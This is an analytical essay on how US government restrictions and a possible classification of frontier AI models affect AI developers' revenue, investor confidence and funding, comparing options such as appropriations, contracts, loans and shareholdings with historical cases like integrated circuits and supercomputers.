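Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Nobody knows how much customers would have bought. As a rough guide to the scale, 18 days of sales at the midpoint of Anthropic's May and July run-rate revenue would be worth about $2.8 billion.

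Suppose Fable 5 would have provided a fifth of those sales. Anthropic would have lost about $550 million in revenue if the model's customers had bought nothing instead, or about $275 million if they had done the same work with Opus 4.8 at half the price. The larger loss is less than 5% of the second quarter's revenue, so it would be barely noticeable in a quarter when revenue grew 144%.

The real loss may have been smaller because Anthropic was short of chips. After Fable 5 returned, the company planned to leave it out of subscriptions and charge for each use. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes that plan to worries about computing capacity. A developer short of chips can use those meant for a banned model to serve customers of its other models, except in a full cut-off.

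Willison thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then forced Anthropic to put Fable 5 back into its more expensive subscriptions from July 20. He wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training to free up enough chips. A rival changed Anthropic's plans within three weeks of the model's return, which suggests a ban of several months on one company would have cost it much more than an 18-day ban.

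The directive may also have made customers quicker to leave Anthropic in future. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every program that relied on the two models and to be ready to switch to others. Companies that followed the advice would lose less if the government restricted another model, but they would also find it easier to move to a competitor. Any such effect would have appeared in the third quarter at the earliest. Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, but there are several possible reasons.

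### How investors reacted

Anthropic had no listed shares in June, so only a few investors could react immediately. A contract that tracked the value of its shares fell 3.7% on the news, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. If a full cut-off would destroy 90% of the company's value, as the comparison with defence contractors suggested, a 3.7% drop would mean traders thought a cut-off had become about four percentage points more likely. But they had only $8.6 million in open positions, so the drop is weak evidence of the views of the much larger investors that Anthropic depended on.

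FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared its predictions from before and after the directive. Its central forecast of Anthropic's run-rate revenue for May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, because the best-selling products used older models. Its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list on the stock market before late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. FutureSearch also lowered its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion once the government lifted the directive. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they show the effects on sales and investment separately.

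The delay was predicted because Anthropic would have had to describe an active order against its best product in its prospectus, and questions from the financial regulator could have pushed the listing into 2027. Without the money from its November listing, Anthropic would have had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments instead of $249 billion. If a full cut-off had followed, it could have paid for about 14 months of training at fourfold growth instead of 19. So even an order that barely reduces sales could shorten how long a developer can keep training, if it comes just before a large share sale.

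By September, bettors had largely stopped worrying about Anthropic's stock market listing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that odds on the prediction market Polymarket implied an 88.5% chance of a listing by the end of October. Suppliers also kept signing large contracts with Anthropic. The company listed in November, slightly later than bettors had expected but about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast, and at a much higher valuation than before the directive.

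David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that investors should have expected the government to intervene in a technology this powerful. He also thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. A developer that held back a model for this reason would also lose sales, though no restriction would appear in the law or in its accounts.

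### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes towards the company could reduce revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes more specific warnings that future orders or laws could stop Anthropic from serving customers with links to China, require technical controls on access, or limit which models it may deploy, and that competitors in countries with looser rules might then develop models faster. The company also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

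Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, and they seldom say how likely each risk is. Buyers of Anthropic's shares in November paid a high price despite the warnings, so most of them must have thought that a long restriction was unlikely or that the company would survive one.

### Customers that the White House approves

By mid-July, the government had gained a say over the restricted models without issuing another public order. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had previously chosen their own partners, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. The White House called participation in its own programme, Gold Eagle,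 voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed that.

Of the year's restrictions, this one most resembles the market that classification would create, because the government chooses the buyers. But the buyers can be private companies using the model for their own business, which the need-to-know rule for classified information would normally prevent. The approvals also covered only the restricted models, so both developers could still sell their other products to anyone.

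A restricted model may not command a high price for long. Mythos 5.2, a later model for approved security teams and life scientists, starts at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is 68% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to run the model, but customers also had better alternatives by then, including models on general sale. A developer whose restricted models were years ahead of the rest of the market could probably charge more.

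### The pause that Anthropic chose

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with its technology. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following.

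This resembles a single-company, frontier-only cut-off, since Anthropic kept selling its existing models and its rivals could still release new ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He rejected a halt to AI development altogether.

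Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have thought a more careful company was less likely to face a theft or another government order. They may also have been relieved after weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption. In either case, they could expect Anthropic to decide when the pause ended. Shareholders who approve of a delay under the company's control might still sell if the government imposed one with no end date.

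A longer pause is possible. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 24 that many employees doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could ever be released safely. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the debates. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026) lists three options under discussion: keeping future frontier models for internal use, selling narrower products with limited access, or stopping the training of more powerful models.

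If developers kept the new models internal, they would have to pay for them by selling weaker ones, as they would in a frontier-only cut-off, but they could still use the new models and change their minds. The discussions suggest that a developer might lose its frontier sales without government action.

### Why a lasting cut-off could go differently

Anthropic's revenue grew during the restrictions mainly because businesses were adopting AI coding tools that ran on its unrestricted models. The restrictions may have slowed that growth, but estimating by how much would require knowing what Anthropic would have sold without them. For example, if general sales of Mythos Preview would have added 10% to second-quarter revenue, keeping it off the market cost Anthropic more than $1 billion in lost revenue, even though its revenue still more than doubled.

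Customers also never had to wait long for something better. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for about two months, and Opus 4.8 was probably good enough for most of the work people would have used Fable 5 for in June. None of the restrictions lasted long enough to show how many customers would stay with an ageing model.

The cash calculations remain untested too, because Anthropic never had to live on its savings or ask suppliers to release it from contracts.

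The November pause could provide better evidence if it continues into spring. Anthropic would then have gone several months without a new frontier model on general sale, while OpenAI remained free to release its own. Anthropic's accounts for early 2027 would show how much revenue it had kept.

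## Government money as a replacement for sales

The US government could afford Anthropic's computing bill at its autumn 2026 rate of about $40 billion a year, which is less than 4% of the defence budget now before Congress. But if the bill kept quadrupling each year, it would exceed that budget in under two and a half years. Public money could replace sales for long only if training costs grew more slowly, or if Congress spent on a scale it has seldom approached outside a war or pandemic. Congress would also have to act before developers' savings ran out.

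### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as yardsticks

People who want a national AI programme often compare it to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated how much training a project on that scale could pay for. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year, equivalent to about $122 billion when they wrote. NASA's budget peaked during Apollo at about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion.

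They first worked out how many chips $244 billion a year would buy over three years. They assumed that 80% of the money went on hardware, that each dollar bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year, and that this improved by 30% a year. The chips would then run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their peak speed, with a less precise kind of arithmetic that doubles the speed:

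operations = 0.8 × 244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2

The answer is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

For their other estimate, Berg and Ho assumed that the government pooled the chips American companies already had or were about to buy. AI hardware in the United States was then worth about $99 billion, and they expected companies to add an average of $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the pool would be equivalent to 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results and is about 500 times the computation used to train xAI's Grok 3, the largest model at the time.

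### Whether the estimate still holds

There are now more chips to pool than Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled that year. If it tripled again in 2026, it would reach about 60 million. Even if only half were in the United States, a pooled project would reach 27 million one year earlier than they expected.

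But the government has not started buying. If it spent $244 billion in 2027 alone, the same formula gives about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a quarter of the headline figure. The chips would also have to arrive by September to leave 100 days for the training run. So the estimate for the end of 2027 still looks achievable if the government takes control of most of the country's AI chips, but not if it only spends as much as it did on Apollo.

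Private investment is also now large compared with both historical budgets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. The four companies invested over $210 billion in the third quarter, nearly as much as an Apollo-sized project would spend in a year. The research firm TrendForce expects investment by nine American and Chinese cloud companies to grow by another 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

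| Spending | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute, at its third-quarter 2026 rate | 39.5 |
| OpenAI's planned compute for 2026 | 50 |
| The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP | 122 |
| NASA's peak share of GDP | 244 |
| Investment by four American companies in 2026 | 720–740 |
| Investment by nine cloud companies in 2026 | 957 |

If Anthropic's bill quadrupled each year, it would pass the Manhattan figure in about ten months and the Apollo figure in about 16 months. Its spending has recently grown faster than that. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Sacra. For the third quarter, Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) gives an increase of 382%, or 4.8 times as much. If Anthropic and OpenAI both keep growing at their usual rates, their combined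 bill will reach roughly $140 billion a year by the end of 2026.

The comparison slightly understates what government money could buy, because developers mostly rent their chips, while a government that bought chips could use them for several years. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, a Manhattan-sized budget would pay for about 3.2 gigawatts of data centres a year and an Apollo-sized one about 6.4. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and outside forecasters expected it to have five or six by the end of 2026. An Apollo-sized budget would therefore pay for about as much capacity in a year as OpenAI alone plans to add in 2027.

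The Manhattan Project was also short. It had cost about $2 billion in total by the end of 1945, or 0.9% of one year's GDP. The same share of GDP today would be about $270 billion. Anthropic's compute alone would cost that much in 20 months at fourfold growth.

### What the government spends on AI now

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The full $200 million would pay for less than two days of Anthropic's computing at the autumn 2026 rate. The Pentagon did not promise to spend that much, and it committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing.

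The administration then asked for much more. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. That includes $46 billion for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". DefenseScoop reports $29.5 billion for what appears to be the same effort, and describes a plan for AI supercomputers and highly secure data centres. The $46 billion may include related projects or money for later years.

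Most of this money would buy machines for the military rather than fund developers' research. The government could let a developer train models on those machines, but $46 billion would build only about 1.2 gigawatts of computing capacity. Forecasters expected Anthropic to have five or six by the end of 2026.

Congress may not provide the money either. The administration sought $1.5 trillion for defence, including $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of the Senate pass a budget bill. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reported that one item, $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", depended entirely on reconciliation and had received nothing in earlier years. After Democrats gained seats in the November midterms, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reported that a reconciliation bill was probably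 no longer an option. The likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was discussing a $1 trillion cap on defence. Later that month, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and expected a total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

The bill before the Senate would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It would put about $69 billion of the administration's proposed one-time spending into the regular budget, including $9.4 billion for missile defence and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. The intelligence agencies' entire budget, about $106 billion in fiscal 2024, would not cover Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing costs at the rate expected by the end of 2026.

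Money for training would most naturally come from the research part of the defence budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $203 billion for research, development and testing, including $19.4 billion for the Army, $29.9 billion for the Navy and $67.4 billion for the Air Force. Anthropic already spends more on compute than either the Army or the Navy would spend on research. If its compute bill quadrupled again, to $158 billion a year, paying it would take more than three-quarters of the military's research budget. Congress would then have to cut weapons programmes deeply or find new money.

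### Annual appropriations

If classification ended all commercial sales, the most direct replacement would be an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a given sum. Taxpayers and the government's lenders would provide the money. No law caps the amount, and Congress could attach any conditions, including rules on which models a developer trained and who saw them.

Appropriations normally take a long time. Agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins, and Congress often finishes late. It still had not settled the fiscal 2027 budget in late November, almost two months into that fiscal year. When a budget is late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps spending near the previous year's level and generally prevents agencies from starting new programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department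 of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the military operated under such a resolution for all of fiscal 2025, which had never happened before.

Anthropic might be able to tolerate this delay. If it lost its sales in December 2026, its cash would last until mid-2028 at fourfold growth, and money from the fiscal 2028 budget should start to arrive in October 2027. OpenAI would be in more danger because, on the earlier estimate, it would run out of money around the end of September 2027, just as the new fiscal year was due to start. A continuing resolution that autumn could leave it unable to pay for its computing.

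Congress can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, it approved about $2.2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks. A classification order might follow an AI disaster that alarmed Congress just as much, or it might follow a secret assessment that most members had not seen, in which case they would have less reason to hurry. Without a new law, the Pentagon can usually move only several billion dollars a year between programmes, enough for a month or two of Anthropic's computing.

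Developers also need promises of funding beyond one year, because many of their supply contracts run longer. Federal agencies generally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet provided. Congress could solve much of this problem with "no-year" money, which remains available until an agency spends it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, recommends no-year money for a national project but warns that Congress dislikes it because members give up some control over the agency's budget.

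### Contracts that repay costs

Once an agency has money, it can pay a developer through a cost-reimbursement contract. The developer bills the agency for its costs, and the agency repays those it accepts and adds a fee. Governments use such contracts when nobody can predict what the work will cost, which is usually true of AI research. An agency can let work begin within weeks and settle the final terms later, but it can't commit more money than it has available.

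Federal law limits a fixed fee to 15% of the estimated cost for research and 10% for most other work. If an agency paid for all of Anthropic's computing, at $39.5 billion a year, and $10 billion of staff and other costs, the fee could be at most about $7.4 billion. Anthropic would have to pay interest on its loans out of that fee, because federal contract rules do not normally reimburse it. If it had borrowed the full $42 billion that Broadcom has offered towards chip rent, interest at 9% would be about $3.8 billion a year, about half of the maximum fee.

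These contracts give the government considerable control. Auditors check the accounts, and the agency can refuse to pay costs it considers unreasonable. If the Pentagon pays the whole cost of developing software, it usually gets unlimited rights to use and share it. The government might then give a developer's model to a competitor to improve. Developers can negotiate better terms through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual contract rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was of this kind.

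A developer with one customer would also have little bargaining power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, after a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single supplier. If Anthropic had no commercial customers, a similar dispute could end its training programme.

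### Loans and guarantees

The government could also lend money to a developer or guarantee loans from private lenders. Either can finance a large data centre with little public money at the start, because Congress has to appropriate only the amount that officials expect to lose. An appropriation of $10 billion supports $100 billion of loans if officials expect to lose 10% of the amount lent, but only $12.5 billion if they expect to lose 80%.

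In 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon $500 million to support up to $100 billion of loans for industries important to defence. That implies an expected loss of 0.5%, which would be far too low for a developer that had just lost its commercial customers. If classification ended all its commercial sales, the developer would have to repay a loan mostly with money from government contracts.

Loans make more sense in a frontier-only cut-off, where sales of older models could help repay them. They would also suit power stations, which keep their value if a developer fails. In return for a loan, the government could require a developer to keep enough cash, protect its models or give up some shares, but lenders have less say over daily research than a customer who pays all the costs. Reviewing a loan also often takes many months.

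Government backing for AI companies' debts is politically awkward. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make chips cheaper to finance. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

### Government shareholdings

The government could also buy newly issued shares in a developer. It did something similar in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised but not paid. Such a purchase can be quick if Congress has already provided the money. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a May 2026 deal in which the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies $2 billion for quantum computing in return for shares.

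In June 2026, the administration discussed a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to the government and a public fund would pass the returns on to American households. The plan would not have paid for training. President Trump said it would make the public "a partner with the companies". Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of the large AI companies. Both plans were meant to share out the developers' expected profits, which ending commercial sales completely would destroy.

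If the government bought new shares after a full cut-off, it would soon own much of the company. Suppose Anthropic had spent its savings and was worth $136 billion, the value suggested by the comparison with defence contractors. The government would get 47% of the company for $122 billion, one year of a Manhattan-sized budget. A second purchase of the same size at the same share price would bring its stake to 64%. It could then vote on who ran the company, unless its shares carried limited voting rights. It would still have to find money for the following year.

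### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can make companies accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's, though it still has to pay for them. It can do this in days, and the Act protects suppliers from claims by customers whose orders they delay as a result. This power would help a developer that had government money but could not get chips or electrical equipment.

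The government can also use the Act to pay for expanding production, but the sums have been small compared with the cost of AI training. At the start of the pandemic in 2020, Congress added $1 billion to the fund for this purpose, which would cover about nine days of Anthropic's spending on computing at the autumn 2026 rate.

The Defense Production Act gives the government considerable power over priorities and supplies. By putting its own project first, the government could delay everyone else's data centres and decide which developers could expand. Berg and Ho suggest that it could also use the Act to requisition power stations, but that probably overstates the Act's reach, because Congress let the law's original power to seize property lapse in 1953.

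### Who the proposals expect to pay

Several proposals for national projects assume that Congress would pay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "IV. The Project", part of his influential 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that Congress would "appropriate trillions for chips and power". He expected a government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture in which developers worked for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He expected commercial uses of the most advanced models to come after the initial danger had passed.

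Aschenbrenner pointed out that when the pandemic arrived, Congress spent more than 10% of GDP within weeks. That is good evidence that Congress can find trillions of dollars when frightened. But pandemic relief was temporary, and a project on this scale would need money every year. At $1 trillion a year, it would cost about 3% of GDP, nearly as much as the defence budget. In 2026, Congress was reluctant to add even half that amount to defence.

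He also thought Congress would have to be involved, partly because of the trillions of dollars required. Private investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year without Congress, but the companies and their investors are spending so much because they expect to sell AI widely. His plan would postpone many of those sales, so Congress might have to replace money that private investors would otherwise have provided. His arguments about espionage and military control do not depend on his claim about funding.

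The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks. It asked Congress to let agencies sign multiyear contracts with AI and cloud companies, and to give their suppliers the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, which would help with scarce equipment. The commission did not name a sum, so Congress would still have to decide how much to spend.

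Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything. They noted that the large cloud companies expected to invest $300 billion in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending, the part Congress sets each year. The equivalent share for 2026 is about 40%. They would let private investors keep paying for research and receive profits from any model the project could sell safely. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have less reason to fund.

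This is a more realistic way to pay for a national project, but it depends on having something to sell. If investors wanted a yearly return of 10% on the $117.6 billion they put into Anthropic in November, the company would eventually need profits of about $12 billion a year on that money alone. Sales of older or restricted models might provide this in a frontier-only cut-off, but in a full cut-off the government would have to provide the profits. Harris and Harris also suggest tax breaks for investors, but a lower tax on profits would do little to attract investors who don't expect any profits.

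In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects a national project altogether, opposing both state ownership and government shareholdings. He argues that officials would choose which companies and technical ideas to support, a choice he thinks competing companies make better. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation, which would leave developers' current source of money alone but offer no replacement if the government decided that a model was too dangerous to sell. His argument about competition would still matter in that case, because the government could pay several developers instead of one. But a Manhattan Project-sized budget could not support even Anthropic and OpenAI at the combined rate expected by the end of 2026.

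Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to nationalise the AI companies without compensating their owners. The Act no longer contains a general power to seize companies, so Congress would need to pass a new law. The Constitution would normally require compensation for taking the companies, and the owners would sue.

Even if the government took over Anthropic without paying for it, the company's savings would fund training for only about 19 months at fourfold growth. The government would also get Anthropic's models, but not most of the chips, which Anthropic rents. Once the savings ran out, the government would have to pay the rent or seize the chips as well, and private investors would be unlikely to help.

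### Chips and power

Even if the government found the money, it would have to wait for equipment. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. By May, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year, and Nolan quotes Anthropic as saying that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. A government project that needed chips immediately would pay similar premiums or take chips from other companies. Harris and Harris add that factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, so a war there could cut off the supply. Moving production to the United States would take years.

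Classification could ease the chip shortage if it stopped every American developer's commercial sales, because the chips that now serve customers would become available and rents would probably fall. Anthropic and OpenAI together used an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If only one company lost its sales, its rivals would soon need the chips it freed up.

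Power may be harder to find than Berg and Ho thought. They estimated that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. Large power stations have usually taken about five years to build, but companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho concluded that the government could direct enough of that capacity to one site, and that chips would run short before electricity.

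Their figure looks low, though. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need about 30 gigawatts. Even if newer chips used half as much electricity for the same work, the project would need about 15 gigawatts, nearly twice the planned gas capacity. The project could avoid building so much capacity in one place by using data centres that already have power, but chips far apart are harder to use for a single training run.

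### Cleared staff and time for research

Investigating someone for a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2024. If a developer's compute quadruples each year, it grows about two and a half times in that period. Temporary clearances can be faster. The government generally gives full clearances only to citizens, and Harris and Harris write that a large share of researchers at America's leading AI developers are Chinese nationals. Even a fully funded developer could therefore lose some of the people it needed most.

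Pay would be another problem under a cost-reimbursement contract. Federal law caps reimbursement for each employee's pay at about $670,000 for 2025, although agencies can make exceptions for some scientists and engineers. Top AI researchers can earn many times that, often in shares. If they wanted cash instead after a classification order, much of it might have to come out of the developer's fee.

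Some research also has to be done in sequence. Berg and Ho point out that developers test their methods in smaller runs before a much larger one, and a bigger budget cannot let them run all of those tests at once. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and far more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. If training stopped for six months while Congress arranged the money, the government could pay for more experiments afterwards, but they might not make up all of the lost time.

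## Earlier technologies that depended on government buyers

Government buyers have kept technologies at the frontier before, but the sums were small by the standards of AI, and commercial customers usually came to pay for most of the progress. Military and space programmes bought nearly all the first integrated circuits. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies were the main customers for American supercomputers for decades. Communications satellites faced a milder restriction than classification in 1999, when Congress put them under weapons export controls, which made foreign sales harder but left the American market open. Governments bought all three technologies year after year, whereas the Manhattan Project and Apollo shrank once they had reached their goals.

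### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working one in 1958. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a paper from the research organisation RAND, he had no government funding but knew that the military wanted smaller electronics. In 1959, Robert Noyce of Fairchild designed a version that was easier to mass-produce.

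Commercial buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits. IBM, the chip companies' largest private customer, decided against using them in its new computers. NASA chose them for Apollo's guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. For about the next two years, government agencies bought almost all the integrated circuits produced.

| Year | All integrated circuits sold, millions of dollars | Sold to the US government | Government share |
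|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% |

Government purchases of chips more than tripled between 1964 and 1968, but commercial purchases grew about 33-fold, from $6 million to $197 million. The high prices that agencies paid for early chips made it worthwhile for companies to start production. By filling large orders, the companies learned to make chips more cheaply, and cheaper chips attracted commercial buyers. Companies also spent heavily on research because they expected to sell to those buyers. Noyce wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that $2 million of initial government spending had led to about $100 million of research and development.

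The government's share of semiconductor sales fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977, even though its spending doubled. Chip companies had less reason to meet the military's special requirements. Weapons needed chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and the military wanted to buy the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. By the late 1970s, the chips in weapons were well behind those in commercial products.

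### The Pentagon's attempt to catch up

In 1979, the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme to give the military up-to-date chips again. It was supposed to cost about $200 million, but by 1988 the total was approaching $1 billion, then enough to build about five leading chip factories.

The programme worked in the laboratory. Its first chips met their goal of a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips of 1979. In May 1988, IBM announced a working chip from the second phase, which aimed for features half a micron (half a thousandth of a millimetre) wide. Intel, which had refused to take part, was then preparing a commercial chip with one-micron features. The programme was therefore ahead of Intel on feature size, and smaller features let designers fit more circuits on a chip.

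But few of the chips reached weapons. GAO (1985), the audit office of Congress, found significant delays in the first phase. It advised the Pentagon not to spend another $62.2 million subsidising the use of the chips in weapons, but the Pentagon disagreed. Three years later, Slomovic found that only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was getting them. Managers of other weapons programmes did not want to risk untried chips that still cost more than older ones. The VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990) says that the technology steadily entered military and commercial products. The office was judging its own work, but the chips may have spread after a slow start.

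Two strong chipmakers, Intel and AMD, cited possible security restrictions as a reason not to take part. The companies that did take part invested about $300 million of their own, probably because they hoped to sell similar chips commercially. The Pentagon then restricted commercial use to keep the Soviet Union from copying the chips, and the companies worried that Japanese rivals would win the much larger commercial market in the meantime. Bell Labs had earlier feared that officials would classify the transistor, so it told the military about the invention only a week before it told the public.

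An AI developer has a similar reason to refuse a government contract that might allow officials to classify its next model. In the 1960s, government purchases attracted private money because a commercial market was likely to follow. Classification would instead cost the developer a commercial market it already had, along with the investors who were counting on that market.

The cost of AI is also growing much faster than government purchases of integrated circuits did. Those purchases grew by about 75% a year between 1962 and 1968, starting from $4 million. Anthropic's compute bill has been quadrupling each year and is already about $40 billion.

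However, AI suits government buyers better than chips did in two ways. Weapons needed special chips in small numbers, while an agency that wants help with software or documents can use much the same model as a bank. The agency can also start using a new model without redesigning equipment, whereas using a new chip could mean redesigning an aircraft.

### Supercomputers before the end of the Cold War

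The industry that builds supercomputers, the fastest computers of their time, grew out of wartime code-breaking and weapons research. All 39 machines of the first two computer models that American companies produced in volume, in the 1950s, went to defence customers, according to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005). Government agencies then paid IBM and Sperry Rand to build machines about ten times as fast as anything on the market. Both companies later left the supercomputer business, and IBM concentrated on the fast-growing and very profitable market for ordinary business computers.

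Control Data and then Cray Research took their place. Cray Research sold its early machines to government laboratories and agencies, according to Reference for Business, and delivered the first, a Cray-1, to Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, in 1976. The Cray-1 was fast, and a given amount of computing cost about as much on it as on an Apple II, the best-value small computer of the day. So a company that sold mainly to the government could lead the world without charging much more than commercial firms did for the same work. Cray still wanted other customers, and Buderi's *Cray Opens New Markets For Supercomputers* describes a team of 60 salespeople, engineers and scientists whose job was to sell to companies and universities.

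Personal computers then let chipmakers spread design costs over millions of sales. If a processor costs $100 million to design, a company that sells 100 supercomputers has to recover $1 million from each, but a chipmaker that sells ten million processors has to recover only $10 from each. By the late 1980s, one of these cheap processors could often beat a single supercomputer processor at simple calculations, and engineers were learning to link hundreds of them together.

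Japanese companies were also catching up. Between 1986 and 1992, their share of the world's vector supercomputers, the kind Cray made, rose from over 20% to over 40%. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded to Japan's advances with a programme that spent more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, partly on new kinds of supercomputer. The National Research Council lists more than 40 failed supercomputer ventures, many of them inspired by that programme. But surviving American companies hired engineers from the failed ventures and used much of what they had learned.

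### Supercomputers after the Cold War

Federal demand for supercomputers continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Nextgov's *Scalable architectures give supercomputing new life* (1996) describes it as "strong and steady", although agencies were changing how they bought computers. This demand was not enough to keep the specialist companies financially healthy.

*NSA and the Supercomputer Industry*, an article from about 1995 in an internal journal of the National Security Agency (NSA), shows that one of the largest buyers of supercomputers was worried about the industry. Sales of systems costing over $10 million were falling by almost half each year, and 16 American companies had failed or left the business within a few years. The agency depended on Cray Research for much of its code-breaking, but Cray's revenue had stalled at about $950 million a year. The article warned that "NSA alone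 cannot sustain the health" of Cray or its competitors, and recommended looser export controls so that the companies could find more buyers. Code-breakers have more reason than most people to keep fast computers from foreign governments, so their support for exports is good evidence that the companies needed other customers.

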